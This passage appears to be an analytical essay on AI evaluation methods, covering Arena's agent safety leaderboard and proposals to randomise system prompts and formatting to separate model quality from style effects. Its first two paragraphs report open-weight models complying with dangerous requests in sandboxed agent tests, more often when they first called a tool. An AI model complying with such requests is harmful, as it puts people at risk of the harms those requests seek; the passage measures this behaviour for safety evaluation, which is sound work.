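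An evaluator can also give up live use and test every model on the same requests, so that a model's behaviour can't change which requests count towards its score. 凤凰网科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports that Arena's agent safety leaderboard of 3 December tested 15 open-weight models on the same 735 dangerous requests, five times each, in a sandbox without internet access. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

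In the same test, models complied 26.9% of the time when they first called a tool, compared with 2.1% when they first replied in text. But the first move was part of the models' own behaviour. A model that is going to refuse has little need to call a tool, so the first move may only reflect whether the model was already going to comply. The gap therefore doesn't show that making agents write before they act would prevent most of the harm. Testing that would require assigning the first move at random.

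### Randomising length and formatting

The same reasoning applies to length. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Neither Arena's changelog entries from late April to 26 October 2026 nor the summaries of its research posts from November 2025 to November 2026 mention such a trial. The closest live experiment is in Search Arena, which chooses citation styles at random.

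Agent Arena's method allows for this experiment. Arena designed it for agents with several components, each drawn independently, and plans to include the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) among them. So far Arena draws only the main model at random. If it also drew one of two system prompts, asking for either brief or detailed answers, the success rates might look like this.

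| | Brief answers requested | Detailed answers requested |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 55% |
| Model B | 52% | 65% |

B leads by 2 points when both models are asked for brief answers and by 10 when both are asked for detail. Asking for detail adds 5 points for A and 13 for B, a difference that style control's single coefficient for length can't represent. A company that keeps its model's answers brief would want the 2-point figure. These figures compare the models under the same instruction, not at the same number of words, but that is the comparison a company needs if it plans to give its model that instruction.

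Formatting would be easier to randomise. A site could strip the bold and heading formatting from a random half of the answers before displaying them, leaving the wording unchanged. The difference in votes between the two halves would be the effect of formatting. To decide how much of that effect is bias, the site would still need an outside measure, such as whether readers could find a particular fact.

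Arena would have enough sessions. If it spread one week's 128,244 sessions evenly over the 18 models on its first leaderboard and two system prompts, each combination would get about 3,560. With success rates near one half and an outcome for every session, the gap between two models under one prompt would have a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. If only a tenth of sessions ended with a click, the margin would be about 7 points, and Arena would need ten weeks of sessions to get it back to 2.3. More sessions would not help if detailed answers also made users more or less likely to click, because the sessions with clicks would then be a selected group again.
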